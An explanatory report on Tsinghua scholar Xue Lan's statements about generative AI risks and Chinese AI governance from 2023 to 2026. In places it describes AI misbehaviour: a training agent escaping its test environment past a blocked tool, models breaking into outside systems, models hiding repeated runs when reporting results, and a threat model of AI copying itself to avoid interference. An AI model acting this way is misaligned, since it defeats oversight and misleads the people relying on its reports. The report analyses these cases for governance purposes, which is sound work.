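# Xue Lan on ChatGPT and the Risks of Generative AI, 2023–2026

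## Who Xue Lan is and where the statements come from

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Xue has often spoken and written, in Chinese and English, about how fast AI is developing, what could go wrong, how governments should regulate it and how rival countries might cooperate on it. Because Xue advises the Chinese government and has also signed warnings about AI catastrophe alongside Western scientists, foreign readers look to Xue's remarks for clues to what Chinese policymakers think.

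Three terms come up throughout. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, video or code, as ChatGPT does. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes from year to year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though researchers don't agree on an exact definition.

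### Career and posts

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996, according to the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) biography *Lan XUE* (2025). At Tsinghua, Xue rose through the School of Public Policy and Management and was its dean from 2008 to 2018. Xue's research covers innovation policy, crisis management and global governance.

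Xue's main current posts are both at Tsinghua, as dean of Schwarzman College and dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Schwarzman College runs a master's programme with about 80 percent of its students from outside China. I-AIIG makes recommendations on Chinese AI rules and studies those of other countries. Xue is also an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon, a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution and a member of the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration.

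Xue's government posts are advisory. *Lan Xue*, a biography published by the journal publisher KeAi, lists Xue as a counsellor of the State Council and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. The committee advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the committee published ethical norms for AI that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times.

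Neither post makes Xue a government spokesperson. Singer, Elmgren and Guest call Xue an "external adviser" in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the first draft rules for generative AI. When it released them in April 2023, Xue commented on them to a newspaper, as an outside academic would.

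Still, Xue's role as an adviser does not make him independent. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and say that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Xue also helped to build CnAISDA, a network of institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. American commentators have disagreed about what to call someone in this position. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue to a panel in 2026, Fox News referred to "Chinese AI governance officials", while a *Washington Post* editorial equally opposed to Sanders's approach referred to "two Chinese academics". The editorial's description fits their positions better, although Xue, when asked on the panel what China was doing to regulate AI, answered as a sympathetic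 insider.

Xue's claims about Chinese AI rule-making deserve the most weight, because Xue has worked close to it for years and can explain it at first hand. Xue has mostly reported what technical experts believe about when AGI might arrive, and a reader can go to those experts directly.

### The main statements, 2023–2026

- April 2023, to an English-language newspaper. Xue commented on the draft rules for generative AI in the *South China Morning Post* of Hong Kong, in Cai's *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'*. A Malaysian reprint, The Star's *AI developers must learn to dance with shackles on* (2023), carries the date 25 April.
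- March 2024, in Chinese, to an audience in Beijing. The Intellectual, a non-profit that runs a popular science account on WeChat, hosted a panel with Xue, a founder of the Beijing Academy of AI and the head of research at ByteDance. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk translated it: Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*
- 1 April 2024, in Chinese, to researchers. Xue gave a keynote at an annual academic conference on China's digital economy. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated it, together with remarks that Xue had made shortly before at the China Development Forum.
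- July 2024, in Chinese, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xue presented a team report on global AI governance, which Shi (2024), in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*, summarised for a Shanghai newspaper.
- Late 2025 or after, in Chinese, for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. Xue and two scholars of international relations discussed global governance on its theory page. An English newsletter published the exchange as Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*.
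- 29 April 2026, in English, to an American political audience. Xue joined Sanders's Capitol Hill panel by video, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that night. Xue's own institute gives the date as 30 April, because it was already seven in the morning in Beijing.
- June 2026, in English, to foreign listeners interested in China. Kaiser Kuo interviewed Xue for the Sinica podcast at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, and Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* (2026) first appeared on 25 June.
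- Late July 2026, in Chinese, for *People's Daily*. A reporter interviewed Xue about AI and human agency around the time of that year's World AI Conference. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the conversation.
- July 2026, in Chinese, to an academic conference at Tsinghua. The organisers published this speech on 30 July, and an English version followed in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*.
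- 20 August 2026, in Chinese, for the theory page of *People's Daily*. Xue wrote this article with a researcher from a centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought. A centre at Fudan University carries the English text: Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*.
- 8 October 2026, in Chinese, for general readers. The news service of Shandong province's state broadcaster published Xue's essay on global governance, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) ("The state of global AI governance and its opportunities").

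The list has few entries for 2023 and 2025, but Xue was active in both years. In April 2025 Xue took part in the Singapore conference. According to Xue's later remarks to Sanders's panel, Xue and others brought Chinese AI companies together in Shanghai that summer to sign an updated set of voluntary safety commitments.

### Whose words they are

Xue spoke English on Capitol Hill and in Dalian, so those transcripts come closest to Xue's unedited speech, including false starts. Most of the other statements are translations. Xue is known to have reviewed and revised only one of them, the English version of the July 2026 Tsinghua speech. Pekingnology mentions no such review for the *People's Daily* interview. The Beijing panel needs the most care because Bit Wise used machine translation and corrected only obvious errors. The theory-page conversation is easier to check because Tracking People's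 Daily printed the Chinese beside the English.

Some translation choices affect how Xue's statements read in English. In the April 2024 keynote, Xue complained that many Chinese language models are products of 套壳, which Geopolitechs translates as "encapsulation". The Chinese term means putting a new shell on something, and Xue meant that developers were wrapping foreign open-source models and presenting them as their own. The word 安全 is harder to translate because it covers both "safety" and "security". In a Chinese policy text, it can refer to keeping a powerful AI system under control or to keeping politically sensitive material out of a chatbot's answers. Singer and colleagues often write "safety/security" for this reason, and they find that the assessments required by China's 2023 generative AI rules mainly serve to prevent politically sensitive content. An English sentence in which Xue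 calls for AI "safety" may therefore be narrower or broader than it looks, depending on the context.

### How far public statements show private belief

Chinese experts speak under different conditions from American ones. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three other scientists in the newsletter Logogram, experts who understand the system generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and prominent people occasionally repeat a message on instruction. But the limits are unclear, and where the top leadership has not settled on a position, experts have a good deal of room to speak on their own subjects. What they choose to say in those cases is some evidence of what they think.

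Xue's statements fit this account. The *People's Daily* article of August 2026 has four parts, and each opens with a quotation from President Xi Jinping. The Tsinghua speech, which the organisers had published three weeks earlier, does not mention Xi. The interview with *People's Daily* falls in between, since Xue praises Xi's vision and the party's capacity to learn but later gives a personal opinion about controlling AI. Praise of this kind is normal in a party newspaper, so a reader can learn almost nothing about Xue from it.

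Remarks that question official projects or hurt national pride are better evidence, because Xue did not have to make them. At the Beijing panel, an audience member asked whether the state could pool the country's computing power to achieve AI breakthroughs. Xue answered that this might have worked under the planned economy but would be very difficult today. As Bit Wise points out, China's National Data Administration was building an integrated national computing network at the time. A few days later, in the digital economy keynote, Xue said that the gap between Chinese and American language models had widened. Xue was more guarded before Sanders's panel, but conceded that China's system of AI regulation had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

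Logogram finds it unlikely that the three scientists in the essay warned of AI danger as a show for foreigners, because most of their warnings came in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. Sceptics abroad sometimes suspect that such Chinese warnings are meant to slow competitors down while China races ahead.

The same test can be applied to Xue. In the April 2024 keynote, Xue asked Chinese researchers whether AGI might one day become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. On Capitol Hill two years later, at an event about that danger, Xue's answers dealt with fragmented institutions, slow regulation and the gap between rich and poor countries. Sanders put the question about human extinction to Zeng Yi, the other Chinese guest, and Xue's institute headlined its report *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential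 AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Two occasions are a small sample, and on a panel the chair decides who gets which question. Even so, Xue used the starker language in China, which suggests that the alarm was not put on for Americans.

Vanity is another possible motive. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, and thinks this is more likely the more recent and less substantial their involvement is. Xue does fairly well by that standard. The committee's norms on human control date from 2021. By mid-2025 Xue had signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and co-written a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue also has not claimed to have foreseen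 everything. In the 2024 keynote, Xue recalled that people in the field were less worried about AGI around 2020, and that ChatGPT changed this.

A signature on a joint text is limited evidence of Xue's views, since signatories accept a text without necessarily choosing its words. Allies' reports of Xue's views call for even more caution. At the Capitol Hill panel, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng named Xue among the colleagues behind a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Xue's own answers that evening contain no such call. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, counts Xue in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) among the Chinese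 scientists who have voiced concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. The group's plan depends on Chinese partners, which gives it a reason to interpret Xue's statements generously.

Xue's statements are hardest to interpret when they agree with the official line. In the July 2026 interview, Xue said as a personal view that "humanity must retain ultimate control over artificial intelligence systems". Xi had said much the same at the World AI Conference that month, but Xue's committee had put the principle into its norms five years earlier, so Xue may not have been following Xi. If academics carry ideas up to Chinese leaders, as Singer and colleagues argue, then some official lines began as expert opinions. "Agile governance", Xue's term for regulating early and revising often, is probably one example. In *Agile Governance*, Kuo introduces Xue as one of the idea's architects in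 Chinese policymaking, and Xue now describes it in *People's Daily* as an approach that China advocates. Agreement alone therefore cannot show who persuaded whom or whether Xue is sincere.

The statements Xue has repeated to very different audiences are more useful. He compared regulators and companies to a cat and a mouse at the China Development Forum in 2024, and used the same image with Sanders and with Kuo in 2026. He has complained in even more settings that rules change far more slowly than AI does: at the forum, on Capitol Hill, in Dalian and in both *People's Daily* conversations. Neither idea is particularly flattering to Beijing or Washington, and Xue has hardly changed either to suit his listeners.

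## How fast AI is advancing and what could go wrong

### The pace of progress

The alarm about AGI after ChatGPT was partly about timing. In the April 2024 keynote that Geopolitechs translated, Xue said that some technical experts had thought in 2020 that it was too early to discuss governing AI, but that after ChatGPT leading experts came to believe AGI might arrive much sooner than they had expected. Xue did not say when. Experts can overreact to an impressive product, so their change of mind is weak evidence about AGI itself, but it explains why calls for governance grew stronger.

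A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had just shown Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, and Xue told the Beijing panel that it was a shock, according to Bit Wise. Xue thought Sora showed some imagination, which people had considered uniquely human, and some grasp of how the physical world works. When the moderator suspected that Sora was only imitating, Xue answered that people also learn by taking in information and gradually forming patterns of thought. But two learners can take in the same information and understand it differently, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Sora understood what it had learned. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, said that Sora processed pixels without accurately understanding that one object was a car and another a road.

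Xue was less sure that the field was on the best path. Most large models use the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and Xue asked whether this dependence might lead researchers to miss something better. Li replied that some rival designs looked good at small scale but that none had beaten the Transformer at large scale. Xue still disagreed and cited electric cars, which competed with petrol cars early in the twentieth century, lost, and are now doing very well. The example supports the idea that abandoned designs sometimes return, but it gives no reason to expect the Transformer to stall.

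Models have improved very quickly since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks. It then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

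METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used data on 228 tasks and 26 models, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Some of the early growth on METR's chart was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, and growth since then has been harder.

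A bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. One possible reason is that AI is advancing fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. When METR researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

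In a July 2026 interview, Xue compared the arrival of a new technology to a tsunami. Xue said that societies once had decades or even a century to absorb an invention, but now feel an enormous impact in a very short time. METR's figures support Xue's point about the speed of the technology, but they don't measure how quickly a society absorbs it. Xue also said in the interview that AI had not yet spread through society on a truly large scale.

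### Two ways of sorting the risks

In the April 2024 keynote Xue sorted AI's risks into four levels, from harm to one person up to harm to everyone:

- **Individuals:** discrimination by algorithms, false information, copyright disputes, privacy breaches and forgery.
- **Society:** upheaval in employment and industry, which could widen inequality, and the energy that training consumes. Xue cited an estimate that training ChatGPT produced as much carbon as driving to the moon and back.
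- **National security:** threats to social stability, and military uses.
- **Human survival:** uncontrollable AGI, which Xue also described as a conflict between "silicon-based and carbon-based civilizations".

By July 2026 Xue had three categories of AI risk, which Pekingnology translates as malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. The categories are based on how the harm comes about. Xue called loss of control "the most concerning".

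The two lists differ mainly in which risks Xue regarded as already happening. In 2024 Xue described harms to individuals as the present concern and asked whether AGI might become uncontrollable "one day". Two years later Xue said that misuse and loss of control had both begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting to appear. National security was also no longer a separate category. Ordinary faults, such as bias in a hiring algorithm, don't fit the newer scheme well because they are neither intended nor caused by losing control of the system.

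At the China Development Forum in March 2026, Xue discussed AI agents, which carry out complex tasks on their own, and named three problems: malicious use, hallucination (confident errors) and employment. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), Xue cited a finding that 36.8 percent of 3,984 add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular agent, had security issues. Loss of control, which was the greatest concern four months later, was not among the three problems, though Xue did want people to be able to trace an agent's actions and intervene in them.

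A television interview in August 2026 discussed a documented case of AI misuse, a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 in which criminals used AI to impersonate company executives and persuaded a finance employee to transfer about HK$200 million. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) summarised the interview in *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026) ("AI is racing ahead: how do we hit the brakes?"). Xue noted in the interview that the government already requires labels on AI-generated content, but he thought such technical measures were far from enough.

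Whether loss of control has begun depends on how strictly the term is defined. *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("Loss-of-control incidents are frequent: does AI development need to slow down?"), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (胡, 2026), describes a case from 20 September 2026. An OpenAI agent in training was looking for the author of a blog post. Its search tool found nothing and outside search engines blocked it, so it exploited a flaw in its closed test environment and connected to another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest alert within 12 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to end the training task. Xue's phrase "begun to emerge" is a fair description of this case, because the agent got around a limit that its developers had set. It was not a full loss of control, in which nobody can direct,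 correct or stop a system, because people did stop the agent.

### Jobs and other systemic effects

At the Beijing panel in March 2024, Xue expected AI to affect every occupation that gathers, processes or passes on information, including those in film and television, education, art, medical services, secretarial work and legal assistance. Asked whether the change would take five years or ten, Xue said it depended on how quickly AI improved and institutions changed, because existing institutions strongly protect traditional industries. For instance, a model might draft sound contracts long before the law lets clients do without a lawyer.

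Xue expected a split among scientists too, based on a distinction made by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Xue thought AI might replace many of the researchers who do "normal science", solving puzzles within an accepted framework, but that those who discover new problems and challenge the framework would remain in demand.

Two years later Xue was more worried. At the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan, Xue said that AI affects cognitive as well as physical work, and that new jobs "may not necessarily" appear as they did after earlier technological revolutions. Li (2026), in *Smart tech seen under spotlight, but the real star is human*, adds that Xue wanted stronger social security for workers who lose their income while changing jobs. Ji, in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*, reports that Xue also called for clear red lines on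 how people apply AI. A few days earlier, on a panel with Xue in Beijing, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Christopher Pissarides had taken the more familiar view that AI would displace some jobs and create others.

History supports Pissarides's view, but Xue questioned whether it is a good guide here. When machines took over physical work, many people moved into work that required thinking. If AI can also do much of that work, it is less clear what work people would move into next.

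Early evidence from China suggests that the first people to suffer may be graduates looking for their first job, rather than those Xue had in mind. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said in June 2026 that employers were mostly cutting back on entry-level hiring rather than dismissing staff (Caixin, *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026). Retraining and income support do more for people who have lost a job than for graduates who never get a first one and may have no unemployment insurance.

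Xue has raised two other systemic effects: the distribution of AI's gains and "cognitive offloading", in which people hand their thinking over to machines. In the July 2026 interview, Xue said that the wealth AI creates should not go only to the companies behind it. Xue was fairly hopeful about cognitive offloading, provided that people learn to master the tools and keep using their own curiosity and creativity. In August, Xue again named creativity among the qualities that, taken together, AI may never fully replace. That hope is hard to reconcile with Xue's reaction to Sora in 2024, which was to conclude that AI could have imagination too.

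### The *Science* paper

The three categories Xue used in 2026 closely match a list in the *Science* article that Xue co-wrote: social harms, malicious uses and loss of human control. The article appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal in May 2024. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, Xue's colleague at Tsinghua.

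In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) describe a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. They point out that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, and AI was already helping to write code and design chips. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and they ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next.

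Such systems might pursue harmful goals, whether someone builds them in on purpose or they arise by accident. Developers train AI with a reward signal that usually captures only part of what they intend, and the training data can't cover every situation the system will meet. A capable system with the wrong goal might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself across servers to avoid interference. People might also hand power over to AI themselves. If it works faster and more cheaply than staff, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions could lose to rivals that don't. Bengio and colleagues think an unchecked advance could end in human extinction.

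Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which state what a company will do if its AI shows a particular dangerous ability. Before taking serious risks, developers should have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the danger is within acceptable limits. Governments should require incident reports and access for outside auditors from the start of development, hold developers liable for foreseeable harm, and prepare to license exceptionally capable systems or halt work on them. Bengio and colleagues want strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows.

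Xue's school at Tsinghua, 清华大学公共管理学院, credited the three Turing Award winners with leading the paper and listed Xue among the other contributors in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), so these measures may owe little to Xue. The demands for liability and licensing also fit poorly with Xue's usual preference for nudges over heavy penalties. The April 2024 keynote is a better guide to Xue's views. Xue said there that the paper called for global governance at a critical stage, and Xue did not mention the one-third budget or the power to halt development.

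### The self-improvement argument

By July 2026 Xue's account of how people could lose control centred on AI that improves itself. Xue made the argument in a few sentences, which come to this:

1. AI could learn to carry out the whole process of developing better AI.
2. It could do so with no human engineers involved.
3. Each improved AI could then build the next, in a continuing cycle.
4. Nobody could know what level of capability the cycle would finally reach.

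Xue concluded that this stage "must be avoided". This conclusion also depends on a principle Xue had stated moments earlier, that people must keep ultimate control of AI. The first three premises are only claims about what could happen, so a failure by current models is not enough to refute them. But the evidence is relevant to how close the danger is.

AI could not yet do all of AI research and development in the autumn of 2026, judging by a test from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not been exposed to. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. After adjusting for how much the model's method slowed training, Owen and Bye found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement,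 apparently by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models also fell short of the human method's results, even though the method was probably in their training data.

A study from the summer of 2026, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This seems to fit the division Xue drew from Kuhn, with AI better at solving set puzzles than at finding new directions. But both tests are small. Owen and Bye tried only one human method, and they stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

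The second premise, that engineers drop out, could come true before AI is ready to replace them. Both models in Epoch AI's test made misleading claims about their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of the models' research. Companies decide whether to do this, and Bengio and colleagues had warned that competition could push them to cut back on checking. AI's poor research is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a company in a hurry might remove its engineers anyway.

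The best evidence for the continuing cycle comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research there and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the gain to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

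These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's, because an assistant that writes most of the code can double a laboratory's speed without being able to run the laboratory. Faster research also doesn't guarantee a runaway cycle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The first stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second could still weaken, because experiments also need computing power, which extra labour doesn't supply. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but regards runaway acceleration as "far from inevitable".

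If computing power did hold the cycle back, AI might never reach the levels that worry Xue. That wouldn't refute the fourth premise, which is only that nobody could know the limit in advance. The premise may even understate the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2024 that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so developers are already unsure what their models can do, even without a self-improvement cycle.

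### Whether a pause could work

Xue was the first to bring up a pause in the July 2026 interview, remarking that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. That month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to control the pace of automated AI research. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the self-improvement cycle. The interviewer observed that people would be "out of the loop", and Xue said that this was a stage to avoid. Xue neither endorsed nor rejected a pause, and did not say whether it could work.

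The reply does commit Xue to the view that developers should not let AI take over its own development, which is narrower than a general pause. Developers could accept this and still train more capable models, as long as people stayed in charge of the work. Xue came closer to a practical answer in August, when the television interviewer asked how to build brakes for AI and Xue suggested technical red lines, similar to the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

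Individual companies have shown that they can pause training. OpenAI suspended training of its latest models after the agent's escape in September 2026, and Anthropic halted some training for several weeks that month after its models broke into outside systems during security tests, as 胡 reports. Neither case shows whether rivals would all stop together, or for long. Some prominent figures see no need for a joint pause. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between safety and speed a false one, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that talk of human extinction was closer to science fiction than to science.

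Xue's red line would also be hard to draw. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI is taking over research one task at a time, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it can double the pace of research while people are still in charge. A rule against AI that develops itself with no engineers involved would not apply until the last engineer had stopped taking part. To act earlier, regulators would need to agree on how much of the work AI may do and find a way to measure it inside companies that keep most of the evidence confidential.

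## Regulating AI without stopping innovation

### Why rules fall behind

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the rules for it. Kuo, who interviewed Xue in June 2026, pointed out that cars were on the roads before there were speed limits or driving licences. Xue thinks AI is a harder case. New frontier models used to appear about every six months and now sometimes appear within weeks of each other. Biotechnology mainly affects certain sectors, but Xue could not think of an area that AI would not affect.

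Careful lawmaking makes regulation fall further behind the technology. Xue described to Kuo how public policy scholars learn to write a regulation: they review all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, consult experts and the people affected, and take the text through due process. By the time they finish, the technology has changed.

At the China Development Forum in March 2024, Xue named two further difficulties that any government faces at home. First, regulators and companies each lack information the other has. A company may not know what worries the government most, and officials may not understand the risks of a new product. Second, misuse costs little compared with preventing it. In Geopolitechs' translation of the remarks, Xue says that prevention costs far more than the harm it might avert. Taken literally, that would make prevention a waste of money, which is hard to believe of the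 catastrophic risks Xue discusses elsewhere. The claim is more plausible for petty misuse, where it is a reason to try inexpensive measures first.

### Agile governance

Xue favors agile governance, in which regulators act early with imperfect rules, revise them often, work with companies, and prefer nudges to heavy penalties. He admitted to Kuo that the two words are an odd pair, since "governance" suggests something formal and slow. The term is now common among Chinese officials. In China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, called for agile governance that puts up "road signs" instead of stepping on the brakes.

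Xue summarized the idea on Capitol Hill in April 2026. Xue said regulators should stop trying to be accurate and comprehensive all the time and should act quickly, even if the rules have holes, because "you can update later anyway." The Institute for AI International Governance published the exchange in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

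That works for harm that society can repair. If a rule on labelling AI images turns out to be too weak, regulators can strengthen it the next year, but no amendment would help if people had permanently lost control of an AI system. Christopher Pissarides, the economist who shared a panel with Xue in March 2026, warned that governing AI too late could cause irreversible damage. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he proposed that high-risk applications go through stress tests and pilot projects in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trials, before regulators approve them for release.

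Xue accepts part of this. In the July 2026 interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue called advance preparation "essential" and said that past experience can't solve the new problems. Xue has proposed preventive safeguards for AI agents: limits on each agent's permissions, monitoring of the whole process, and secure environments to run them in. Xue's position makes most sense if "update later" applies only to repairable harms. Regulators would still have to decide in advance which harms are repairable, when the technology is new and they know least about it.

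Xue also wants governments and companies to stop playing "cat and mouse", in which companies evade the rules and officials try to catch them. If each side has information the other lacks, this game keeps them from learning it from each other. In 2024 Xue suggested that AI companies learn from how the civil aviation and nuclear power industries regulate themselves. But airlines and nuclear plants also need licences and face inspections, so those examples don't show that self-regulation is enough on its own.

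Xue told Sanders that governments should avoid heavy punishment when a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests". Mild penalties suit rules that officials expect to get partly wrong, because a company may break such a rule without acting badly. But a company that gains more from breaking a rule than it loses from a warning can ignore the warning. The exception for clear danger is also less useful against the risks that worry Xue most, because experts may not agree that a danger is clear until it is too late. Wang would go further than nudges for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars and healthcare, with mandatory standards and continuous monitoring.

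### From the April 2023 draft to the Interim Measures

Xue's example to Sanders of rules made in response to a new technology was the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The internet regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) contrast this timeline with that of laws passed by China's legislature, which can take several years.

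Xue's published comment on the draft that April was more about the technology than the rules. He said in Cai's South China Morning Post article that ChatGPT had led people to see AI as the leading technology of the fourth industrial revolution.

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final text is available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The main changes were these:

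| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | AI-generated content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned content | Providers must retrain the model within three months so that it does not produce the content again | Providers must promptly stop and remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
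| Security assessment | Every public service needs one before launch | Only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people need one |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect users' real identities | No such clause |
| Profiling | Providers may not profile users from what they type | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws don't cover | No fine of its own, but regulators can suspend a service |

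Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2023), reports that regulators removed the clause making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, but the final text still requires data and models from lawful sources. Regulators can still punish companies under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The mild penalties apply only where those laws don't cover the violation.

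Regulators also excluded companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Zou and Zhang regard this as narrowing the draft to encourage research and wider use. The English translation of the draft supports them, since it applies the rules to "research, development, and use" as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence is less clear and can also mean that the rules cover research and development only when the result is a service for the public, in which case regulators clarified the draft's scope without narrowing it.

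Either way, the exclusion gives laboratories room to experiment, as Xue's approach recommends, but it also exempts AI systems that become dangerous before release. The OpenAI agent that got out of its test environment in September 2026 was still in training. A Chinese laboratory training a similar agent for its own use would not have to follow the Interim Measures, though other laws might apply.

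### What companies gained

Close cooperation with companies may weaken regulators, because the companies that know most about AI also have the most to gain from lenient rules. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think that comments from Baidu, SenseTime and other technology companies, and from legal experts and research institutes, helped bring about several of the changes.

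Some of those changes are good examples of what Xue hopes cooperation will achieve. The draft had required developers to guarantee that everything a language model writes is true and to check every claim in the vast amounts of text they take from the internet, which they can't do. But companies could have obeyed the ban on profiling users, so its removal is harder to explain as a technical correction. Sun and Zeng conclude that providers now have more freedom to use what people type to build profiles of them.

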